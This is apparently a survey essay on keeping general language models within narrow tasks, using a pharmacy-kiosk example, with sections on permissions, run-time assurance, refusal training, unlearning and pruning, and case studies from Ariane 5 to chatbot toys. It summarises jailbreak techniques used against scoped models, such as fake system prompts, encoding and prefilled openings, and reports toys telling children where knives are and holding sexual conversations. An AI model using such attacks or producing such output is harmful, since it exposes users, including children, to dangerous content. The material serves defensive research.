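Other designs track the data instead of checking each call separately, and Shi and colleagues describe two of them. CaMeL works out the program's steps from the user's trusted request, so untrusted data can't change them. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and uses the labels to control where the data can go. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, and that FIDES needs somebody to label the sources in advance.

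*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand. This is a serious problem for an assistant that might have to book a flight and then reconcile a budget, but it matters much less for the kiosk, which does the same job all day. An engineer can write the kiosk's few rules once, and a conventional program can fill in the locker number after checking the customer's card. Narrow products are probably the easiest place to apply least privilege, even though researchers have mostly tested it on broad ones.

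### Letting the model choose only from fixed actions

The kiosk's integrator could go further and give the model a closed list of actions, like the list of approved sentences for the screen. The model could only show the collection date, open the locker or call the pharmacist. An ordinary program would fill in the date or the locker number, so the model could not specify which locker to open.

This is an old idea in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder call it a protected subsystem, in which one set of programs has sole access to some data and everything else must reach that data through a few designated entry points. For example, the owner of a salary file could let other people obtain the average salary without letting them read anyone's individual salary.

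Because the kiosk has only three actions, a tester can try each one in every relevant state, such as with no card, an expired prescription or a locker already open. The integrator also doesn't need to maintain rules about arguments. But the kiosk can't do anything its designers didn't foresee. If a customer wants to move a collection to Saturday, an engineer has to add a fourth action or the customer has to go to the counter. This limit is acceptable in most single-purpose products, but it would prevent an agent that writes software from doing its job.

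OWASP gives the example of an application that needs to save its output to a file. A tool that runs any command on the computer would work, but a tool that only writes files would do the same job and could do much less damage.

### Limits on motors and sensors

For physical parts, the integrator can build limits into the hardware, where no instruction from the model can change them. A hardware interlock is a switch or circuit that withholds power unless some physical condition holds. The switch in a microwave oven's door, for example, cuts the power when the door opens, regardless of what the timer's software does. In the kiosk, an interlock could cut the power to all the other locks while one locker stands open, so the parcel firm's leftover routine for opening every door would open only one.

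A range limit restricts how far, how fast or how hard something can move. For example, a motor controller could cap the force on a locker door so that the door can't crush a finger. A rate limit restricts how often something can happen, such as one opening for each scanned card. OWASP groups rate limits with logging as measures that reduce damage but do not prevent it. If the kiosk opens the wrong locker, a rate limit can stop it from opening a second one, but it has already given away somebody's medicine.

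The safest way to limit a sensor is to remove it, for example by ordering the motor board without its microphone. Muting the microphone in software is cheaper, but an update or restart could undo it. If the sensor is part of a chip the product needs, the next best choice is a physical switch that cuts the sensor's power. A phone app can't remove the phone's microphone, so Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends limiting both the tools and the Android permissions a model can use.

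### Run-time assurance

Fixed limits don't suit every machine. A drone's safe speed depends on how close it is to a building, and a limit strict enough for a city street would make it too slow to be useful over open fields. Control engineers handle this with an arrangement called Simplex, which pairs two controllers. A sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is nearing a dangerous state, and then a simple, trusted controller takes over.

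The standards body ASTM International has written this into a practice for unmanned aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which can be a neural network or a commercial component whose source code the buyer can't obtain. Around it, the designer builds four trusted parts:

- An input manager checks incoming data. A compass reading stored as a 32-bit number could be in the billions, for example, so the manager marks anything outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid.
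- A safety monitor continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with a threshold.
- A recovery function can keep the aircraft safe by itself.
- A switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

The threshold has to be inside the real safety limit, because detection and recovery take time. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres and can climb at up to 5 metres per second. If the monitor and switch take 0.4 seconds to react and the recovery function takes another 1.6 seconds to stop the climb, the drone could rise 10 metres. The monitor must therefore act at 110 metres or lower. As with a protective wrapper, a more cautious threshold causes more false alarms. Designers also have to stop the system from switching rapidly between the two controllers.

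The protection works only where the aircraft has both a monitor that can detect the problem and a recovery function that can deal with it. ASTM expresses this as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor works. If the drone's monitor works in any weather but its recovery function doesn't work in strong wind, the drone has no protection in strong wind. The practice requires designers to work out which conditions are covered and to use the system only in those conditions.

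The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that follows this pattern to avoid hitting the ground. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The pilot flies normally until a crash is imminent, when an autopilot pulls the aircraft clear of the terrain and then hands back control.

Like a wrapper, run-time assurance works without a list of the component's latent capabilities. A learned component "may still contain surprises", according to the slides for Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. ASTM says that a firm can also upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Both advantages require a danger that instruments can measure and a simple action known to be safe. An aircraft near the ground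 meets both conditions, but no instrument measures how misleading a sentence on the kiosk's screen is.

### When the task needs the dangerous tool

Least privilege removes powers that a task does not need, so it helps less when the task needs a dangerous one. A product that pays suppliers' invoices must be able to make payments, and a payment to a fraudster can look exactly like a payment to an honest supplier. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop misuse that stays within the privileges a task requires. It also doesn't control what the agent writes to the user. Wu and colleagues point out that the same action can be right for one request and excessive for another, so a fixed permission may be too broad for some requests even if it is correct for the product as a whole.

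Defenders can reply that even when a task needs a powerful tool, the tool can usually do more than the task requires. The invoice product could have a tool that takes an invoice number and, if somebody has approved the invoice, pays the recorded amount to the account on file. It doesn't need one that can send any amount to any account. With the narrower tool, the model would decide when to pay, but not the recipient or the amount.

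For high-impact actions, the integrator can also require a second authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single mistake or deception is enough to open the box. This works only if the second key-holder pays attention. A manager who confirms 200 payments a day may stop reading them, and the perfect score for human review in the Progent experiments came from people who checked carefully.

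Some misuse will still get through, but the integrator can limit its size. If the payment tool is capped at £500 a day, the firm knows the most it can lose before somebody checks the log, even though it doesn't know what might go wrong. The integrator can then judge whether that loss is acceptable, as innocuity requires. At the kiosk, the remaining misuse would be opening the right customer's locker at the wrong time, perhaps before a pharmacist has checked the bag. Requiring the locker program to find the pharmacist's sign-off first would prevent that.

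## The narrowing view: make the model itself unable or unwilling to leave its task

In the narrowing view, the integrator changes the language model itself so that it refuses everything outside its task or can no longer do anything else. Wrappers and permissions, by contrast, leave the model's capabilities unchanged.

If a model can't or won't do something, nobody has to guard against it. If the kiosk's model were unable to advise on doses, the integrator could let it word its own answers, because no filter would have to tell a collection date from a dangerous instruction. Narrowing could also protect customers from accidents nobody has foreseen, which a hazard list can't do. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* makes this case for high-stakes products, arguing that their models should know only what the application requires. An application may still require a lot, but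 an image generator, for example, can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

General safety training doesn't keep a model within its task. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues point out that developers have worked hard to stop models from producing toxic or dangerous text, but have built far fewer safeguards to keep a model within one application. A request can be harmless in general and still wrong for the product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, the answer could breach regulations or professional rules even if it is correct.

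### Training a model to refuse

The most detailed comparison of methods comes from Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They call the task scoping, and the version of the paper that Yunis and colleagues (2026) published later defines it formally. Let D be the set of requests relevant to the product. A perfectly scoped model is a function f such that:

- f(q) is an ordinary answer if the request q is in D.
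- f(q) is a refusal if q is not in D.

The model must also answer relevant requests as well as it did before. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse a small set of requests and accept the rest. Scoping reverses the proportions, so training examples can cover only a tiny part of what the model has to refuse.

The simplest method is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the product places before each conversation. The kiosk's prompt might instruct the model to answer only questions about collecting repeat prescriptions and to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. This requires no training and works with a rented model.

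Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small set of examples. The developer pairs each relevant request with a good answer and each irrelevant one with a refusal, then adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable.

Preference training gives the model two replies to each request and teaches it to favour one. Yunis and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimization (DPO). If a user asked about collection dates, the preferred reply would be the date and the other a refusal. If the user asked for a poem, the preferred reply would be the refusal.

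Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues designed to stop dangerous answers, act on the model's internal representations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Training compares the representations in the original model, r(q), with those in the modified model, r′(q), and reduces two quantities:

- For relevant requests: ‖r(q) − r′(q)‖², the squared distance between the two.
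- For irrelevant requests: max{0, cos(r(q), r′(q))}, where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The first keeps the model's processing of relevant requests almost unchanged. The second disrupts its processing of irrelevant requests so much that it can't produce a sensible answer. The model often repeats the same word, so a product would need ordinary software to replace the gibberish with a polite message.

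Yunis and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that uses the representations in an unmodified model to determine whether the model should answer. A probe works like a wrapper, except that its input comes from inside the model.

Many integrators can't use all these methods. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, which an integrator can fine-tune only if the supplier offers that service. Circuit breakers and probes need access to internal representations, which suppliers of closed models usually keep private.

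### How well the methods worked

Yunis and colleagues tested these five methods, plus fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers, on Mistral, Granite and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The requests came from public collections and included summarising news, judging whether a film review was favourable, continuing a dialogue and solving maths problems. They normally trained on 2,048 relevant and 2,048 irrelevant requests, and tested on 256 new requests in each category. To see whether the training generalised, they included kinds of irrelevant request in the tests that were not in the training data.

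They counted a reply as a refusal if words such as "cannot" or "sorry" appeared in its first 30 characters. For circuit breakers, they also counted repetitive gibberish. They checked samples of these judgements by hand.

When the product's only task was judging sentiment, a system prompt was not enough on any of the three models. How well the other methods worked varied by model. The researchers then gave Mistral several relevant tasks at once. In one version, the relevant tasks were six language tasks, and the irrelevant training examples came from maths and from working out what a described program would produce. The other version swapped the two groups.

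| Method | Language tasks: relevant requests refused | Language tasks: unfamiliar irrelevant requests refused | Maths and programs: relevant requests refused | Maths and programs: unfamiliar irrelevant requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
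| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every method except the system prompt made the model refuse at least 95 percent of irrelevant requests of the kinds used in training. Unfamiliar kinds were much harder to block. With the language tasks, the fine-tuned model was worse at refusing them than a model with only the system prompt, even though it had the same prompt. But fine-tuning improved the model's answers to relevant requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.46 for the language tasks and from 0.15 to 0.26 for maths and programs. Circuit breakers left both scores almost unchanged. The results varied widely between tasks, and the models were small and are now old, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current models.

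The best method depended on how varied the irrelevant examples were. Yunis and colleagues kept the number of examples constant while drawing them from more kinds of task. Circuit breakers were better than fine-tuning at refusing unfamiliar requests when the examples covered few kinds of task, but plain fine-tuning gave the best results when they covered many. A model trained to refuse only maths may learn to refuse maths rather than everything outside its task, and more variety makes that mistake less likely. The pattern was clearest for judging sentiment and less regular for other tasks.

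The variety of examples mattered more than the number, since several methods worked with as few as 128. Circuit breakers were also hard to set up, because small changes in the number of training steps could greatly change performance. The researchers therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

The kiosk has to refuse requests that closely resemble relevant ones. In a similar test, the researchers tried to restrict a model to one kind of summary, such as news, and have it refuse all others. All the trained methods did this well when the training examples included other kinds of summary, but fine-tuning did poorly without those examples. The kiosk's developers should therefore include many questions about doses among the examples to refuse, as well as requests for poems.

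### Attacks, and later improvements

Yunis and colleagues also tested Mistral against users who wanted irrelevant answers and could edit only their own messages. These users tried inserting a false system prompt, encoding the request, giving an example of the forbidden task, asking a relevant question first, and adding an opening such as "Sure, here's a response". In the most elaborate attack, a second language model kept rewriting the request until it got through, but this was tested on only ten requests per category because of its high cost.

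No method came close to stopping every attack. The system prompt and plain fine-tuning resisted attacks poorly. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance between refusing attacks and answering legitimate requests. The probe also resisted attacks well but rejected too many legitimate requests.

The models' internal representations suggest a reason. Fine-tuning and DPO changed only how the model processed the end of a request, while circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole request. Yunis and colleagues suggest that attackers can exploit the parts left unchanged. *OffTopicEval* later tested how far disguised requests can get past a model's stated role.

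Newer methods are meant to make refusals easier to learn or longer-lasting. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, to make image-and-text models refuse questions outside a chosen subject. With only 200 training examples, steering produced more refusals than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 settings. Fine-tuned models refused fewer than 10 percent of out-of-scope questions in some settings and 98 percent in others.

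*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wording of the refusal also matters. A model learns a fixed refusal much as it learns any arbitrary sentence, within about 100 training steps, and easily loses it in later training. The researchers instead trained models to explain what was wrong with each harmful request. A Mistral model trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 24 percent of test requests, rising to 87 percent after further, harmless fine-tuning. When trained on explanations, it gave harmful answers to 11 percent, rising to 70 percent after the same fine-tuning.

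These tests concerned harmful requests, but the finding probably applies to scoping too, because Yunis and colleagues trained their models to give the same short refusal every time. A kiosk that replies "I can't advise on doses, but the pharmacist at the counter can" might keep declining such questions for longer, and would be more useful to the customer. The rise to 70 percent is still a good reason to repeat the tests after any further training.

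### Unlearning and pruning

A model that refuses to give medical advice still contains the knowledge needed to give it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge. In the basic version, the developer collects examples of the unwanted material and adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to produce such material, while training on other examples to preserve the skills the product needs.

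This requires a list of what to remove, which nobody can write in full for the kiosk's model. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, instead ask the developer to specify only what to keep. The method resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list permissions instead of prohibitions. It minimises

L = λ · L_forget + (1 − λ) · L_retain

where L_retain measures how badly the model reproduces good answers in the chosen field, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. To calculate L_forget, the developer has the model generate a wide range of text and measures how far its predictions are from uniform. A model with uniform predictions considers every possible next token equally likely, so it has nothing useful to say. Training therefore erases whatever the model tends to produce, except where the retained examples pull it back. In use, a program checks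 whether the predictions are close to uniform and, if so, displays a fixed refusal.

Sasaki and colleagues applied this to four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping either medicine or mathematics. The medical models answered medical questions about as well as before, and the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell to 1 percent or less. The method suits products whose task the developer can define clearly, but not general assistants.

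The kiosk's developers would have to choose the retained examples carefully. General medical questions would preserve the model's ability to advise on doses, which the kiosk should not do. Conversations about collection dates would be safer, but they might not preserve the knowledge of medicines that the model needs to understand "the little white ones for my heart".

Pruning removes parts of the network, such as individual neurons (small units that each compute one number). Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe a simple procedure:

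1. Measure the model's average error on the wanted task.
2. Disable one neuron or group of neurons and measure the error again. The size of the change is the group's score.
3. Repeat for every group, or estimate the scores if there are too many to test.
4. Delete the groups with the lowest scores, which matter least to the task.
5. Train the smaller network briefly on the task to recover lost performance.

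Pruning would separate skills cleanly if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training small networks on two unrelated artificial tasks, then pruning them to keep only one skill. The networks often retained part of the other skill because the two shared neurons. Further training with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero separated the skills much better.

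The researchers pruned a real language model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, so the model apparently had no distinct set of "Python" neurons to keep. The experiment shows that pruning can make a small Python model, but the researchers didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills.

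### Building a small model

Distillation trains a new, smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. For each piece of text, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. If the training text covers only the product's task, the student has little opportunity to learn the teacher's other skills.

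Michaud and colleagues compared this with pruning. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning an existing model gave better results on Python code than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning also did better on a simple task, recognising handwritten even digits. They call the Python result tentative because they did not fully tune each method. An integrator who wants to be sure unwanted skills are absent might still prefer distillation, since the student model starts without any.

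The most demanding method is to filter the training data and train a new model on what remains. This should prevent the model from learning an unwanted subject, but somebody has to sort an enormous amount of text, and any filter will miss some of the unwanted material. Few integrators could afford to do this for a pharmacy kiosk.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to train a model on unfiltered data and then remove its knowledge of a subject. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, and text on that subject can change only those parameters. When the model trains on other text, the developer temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

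This creates something close to the off switch that EASA's objective RU-03 assumes, because one identifiable part of the model holds the unwanted knowledge. But the developer has to choose the subject before training. A supplier might do this for a widely feared subject such as biological weapons, but is unlikely to do it for every skill a customer's kiosk doesn't need.

### What narrowing can damage

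Removing one piece of knowledge from a model can damage related knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) measured this by making a Llama model forget facts about Steve Jobs's medical history. Before unlearning, the model scored 52 percent on the most closely related questions that it was supposed to still answer. After an established method called NPO, that score fell to 28 percent, while the score on the most distantly related questions fell only from 78 to 73 percent. A newer method, JensUn++, removed the targeted facts and kept the score on closely related questions at 52 percent, so this damage is not inevitable. But the test targeted only a few facts about one man, which is much less to remove than "all medical advice".

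Fine-tuning for a narrow use can also weaken a model's general safety training. Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four models on medical questions and answers alone, with no unlearning, then asked the models harmful questions with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful questions, before | Harmful questions, after medical fine-tuning | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after medical fine-tuning |
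|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% | 19.4% | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.6% | 18.9% | 10.2% | 58.9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.9% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 52.6% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.9% | 13.4% | 26.6% | 45.6% |

The medical examples taught the models to answer and never to refuse, though they were not meant to undo the safety training. Exclusive unlearning used the same medical examples and brought all of these rates to 0.3 percent or less. An integrator who fine-tunes a model for one job should therefore include refusals in the training and retest the model's safety afterwards, even if the new examples look harmless.

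### Whether to use a general model at all

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, doubts that safety-critical products should start from a general model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. The argument begins with what the engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of a bridge's materials, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do or must never do. When problems appear, commercial pressure encourages firms to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design.

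Dobbe considers general-purpose models an extreme case because even their makers can't explain how they work. The people who build them are also far from those who know the setting, such as pharmacists and their customers. Measures added afterwards may reduce unsafe outputs but can't rule them out. Dobbe concludes that, for many safety-critical uses, it makes more sense to build simpler models, or use other solutions, that engineers can analyse and constrain.

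This version takes the narrowing view furthest, and is also an argument against most of the methods above. Fine-tuning, circuit breakers and unlearning all start with a general model and try to correct it. Dobbe would say that they make the model more reliable but don't by themselves make the product safe. Safety depends on the whole system. For example, a wrong weather forecast doesn't have to endanger an aircraft if the pilots have current measurements and know how to respond.

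The opposing argument is that a model needs broad understanding to recognise that a request is outside its task. A customer who asks, "My mother forgot hers yesterday, so is it two today?" never mentions a dose or explicitly asks for medical advice. A model limited to collection dates might take "two today" to mean two packets. Yunis and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The larger ones were generally easier to scope, and probes worked poorly on the smaller ones. However, size is only a rough measure of breadth, and all three were general models.

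Some narrow skills may also be hard to learn without broad training. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which a network had to say whether a set of 16 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. When the training data also included four easier puzzles, each covering four of the digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full puzzle. None of the 40 networks trained only on the full puzzle learned it, even after two billion examples. The researchers describe the puzzle as contrived and note that in many fields developers can train a specialised model on specialised data. A self-driving car's model, for example, doesn't need to be trained on text from the internet.

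Recognising off-topic text may need less breadth than this suggests, since even VALID's small guide could do it in most cases. It would probably struggle with text close to the kiosk's task, such as a question about doses.

How far Dobbe's advice applies therefore depends largely on what input the product has to accept. If users can only supply measurements or choose from a few options, the product doesn't need to interpret unexpected requests, and a simple model or ordinary program is easier to verify. The kiosk could work this way, with a card scanner and a few buttons. The pharmacy would need a general model only if it wanted to let customers ask questions in their own words.

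## Do latent capabilities cause harm when nobody meant to use them?

The five views first disagree about how much an unused capability matters. An avionics engineer spends time on functions the product will never call, while a medical-device engineer mostly leaves them alone. Much of the avionics engineer's effort is wasted if unused functions rarely do anything until somebody deliberately uses them, but the medical-device engineer's list of hazards may be incomplete if those functions also cause harm by accident.

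The best evidence comes from official inquiries into conventional software and first-hand tests of AI products. In some cases, the latent function ran because an old process was still running or an engineer had changed a setting. In others, a user asked an unexpected question, an attacker looked for a way in, or a model did something nobody had requested.

### A routine left running

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a routine that the rocket did not need in flight. Ariane 5 had inherited its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Before launch, the system has to align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. The results mean nothing after lift-off,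 but the routine kept running for about 40 seconds more.

On the earlier rockets, this feature let engineers restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The developers kept it anyway so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

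The accident then unfolded in five steps:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so one of the routine's results became far larger than anyone had expected.
2. The software tried to convert this result into a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed.
3. The system shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had just done the same, because it ran identical software.
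4. The main computer interpreted a diagnostic message from the failed system as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The unneeded routine was one of several causes. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three small enough. Nobody tested the system on Ariane 5's flight path, which the specification did not include. According to the board, the decision to shut down the processor was what finally proved fatal.

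Even so, switching the routine off at lift-off would have prevented the accident, regardless of the other mistakes. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticised the project's reviewers for not realising what the routine might do in flight. Its first recommendation, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless the rocket needs it.

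Tracing code to requirements might not have caught the problem, because the routine did have a requirement, which the engineers had written for an earlier rocket. To catch the problem, somebody had to ask whether that requirement still applied.

### An old function behind a reused setting

In 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after restarting a function it had not used for nine years. The US market regulator, the SEC, describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

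The function, called Power Peg, belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. They reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

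Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Orders with the flag set to "yes" then reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, so the flag started Power Peg there too.

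Supporters of removing latent capabilities and supporters of containing them can both cite this case. Under the avionics standard DO-178C, Power Peg would have been extraneous code that could still run, and Knight would have had to remove it in 2003. But the SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped the trading when the account exceeded it. An engineer who favoured containment would have installed both the order comparison and the automatic stop. Either could have cut the losses sharply, even if everyone at Knight had forgotten that Power Peg existed.

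In both accidents, the unneeded function contained a fault. The alignment routine could not handle a large number, and Power Peg had lost its counter. Neither function caused damage by working as its designers intended, so these cases don't fit neatly into the distinction between latent capabilities and faults. They do suggest that faults in unused functions are likely to go unnoticed, because engineers change the surrounding software and have no reason to test those functions again.

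### A feature that attackers could use

Log4j is a free software library that records, or logs, what a program does. Developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In July 2013 a member of the public proposed a "lookup" feature, which lets Log4j fetch data from another computer when it processes a log message. The volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted the proposal. A program that uses Log4j only to record events doesn't need this feature.

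Programs often log text that comes from outsiders, such as a name typed into a login form. An attacker could type a lookup that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would fetch code from that server and run it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, found that an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the problem in November 2021, more than eight years after the lookup feature arrived. The earliest known exploitation began on 1 December and looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration. The problem, now known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

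Many of those attempts came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems, who were hard to tell from attackers. Criminals used the flaw to install ransomware and mine cryptocurrency. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. Yet the Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and in July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It also warned that no authoritative source tracked attacks, and that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

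This case is closer to a pure latent capability, because the lookup feature did what its author designed it to do. It also shows that an integrator can learn little from the fact that a function has caused no harm so far. An accident happens only when the right conditions arise, but once one person works out how to create those conditions, attackers can do so on purpose in every product that contains the function.

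### Sensors that buyers did not expect

The central unit of Google's Nest Secure home alarm system contained a microphone that the technical specifications did not list. Buyers found out in February 2019, after Google announced that a software update would let the unit respond to voice commands. Google told Business Insider that it had never meant to keep the microphone secret and had left it out of the specifications by mistake. It said the microphone had never been on and was there to allow for later features such as detecting breaking glass.

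If that account is right, the microphone harmed nobody before the update. But buyers had put it in their homes without a chance to decide whether they wanted one there, and the maker could start using it without changing the hardware. An integrator that buys a board with an undisclosed microphone is in the same position as those buyers, and so are its customers.

Tests of two AI toys are less reassuring. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested seven chatbot toys in 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, without anyone attacking the toy or asking it for a picture. It did so even in "Minor Mode", a software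 setting that its maker claims prevents new photographs.

### What chatbot toys did

The fullest evidence about general language models in narrow products comes from chatbot toys. A toy for a three-year-old needs to tell stories, answer simple questions and play games, but PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, told Daily Voice that the models inside these toys are designed for adults.

PIRG first tested such toys in 2025 for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The charity Common Sense Media ran its own tests for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and the BBC and NBC News followed. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the BBC's results, and *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes those of NBC News.

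| Test | Toys | What the testers did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | Four | Held conversations lasting up to an hour | Advice on where to find matches or knives; long sexual conversations |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Three | Asked set questions and played freely, on accounts for ages 6 to 13 | 27 percent of outputs unsuitable for children |
| BBC, November 2026 | Two named | Asked how babies are made and other sensitive questions | A self-harm crisis message from one toy; referrals to adults from the other |
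| NBC News, November 2026 | A plush cat and several others | Asked the cat about historical atrocities | Graphic accounts of massacres and sexual violence |
| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven | Held conversations of varying length | Sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects from two toys |

In most of these tests, a question was enough to bring out the unwanted skill. The GoLabs AI Panda, for example, gave PIRG's researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives in a house and explained how to strike a match. A general assistant should be able to do both for an adult cooking dinner. The skills worked as the model's supplier intended, but the Panda is a product for small children.

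An unneeded ability can appear when nobody has requested it. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that one toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the researchers had not raised, though they had presumably brought up the general subject. Some of the toys NBC tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning. That did little harm, and the makers may have wanted Mandarin for another market.

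A BBC reporter asked a £75 plush bunny to define the word "sexual". Apparently because of a speech recognition error, the toy replied that it could not help with "killing you" and told the reporter to call the emergency services and move away from anything dangerous. General assistants often give this kind of reply to adults in a crisis, so the toy may have been repeating a safeguard from a different kind of product. The BBC could not find out who made the toy, so nobody could explain what had happened.

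The toys' safeguards weakened in long conversations. Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* describes PIRG's 2025 conversations with three of the toys, which lasted between ten minutes and an hour. PIRG found that the safeguards varied in effectiveness and at times broke down entirely. In 2026, the filters in the panda and in a plastic rabbit, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, again became less reliable as conversations went on. One likely reason is that the maker's instructions become a smaller share of the model's input as the conversation grows. The kiosk's integrator can avoid much of this by clearing the conversation after each customer.

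One toy improved greatly between tests. In 2025, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, told testers where to find pills and discussed sexual fetishes, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. In 2026 it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo rabbit gave sexually explicit answers in both years, although its maker had announced a "rigorous" review after the first test. A general model inside a toy therefore makes such answers possible, but how often a child could get one depends heavily on the integrator's work. Amazon has since begun removing many AI toys from its store (Ulanoff, 2026).

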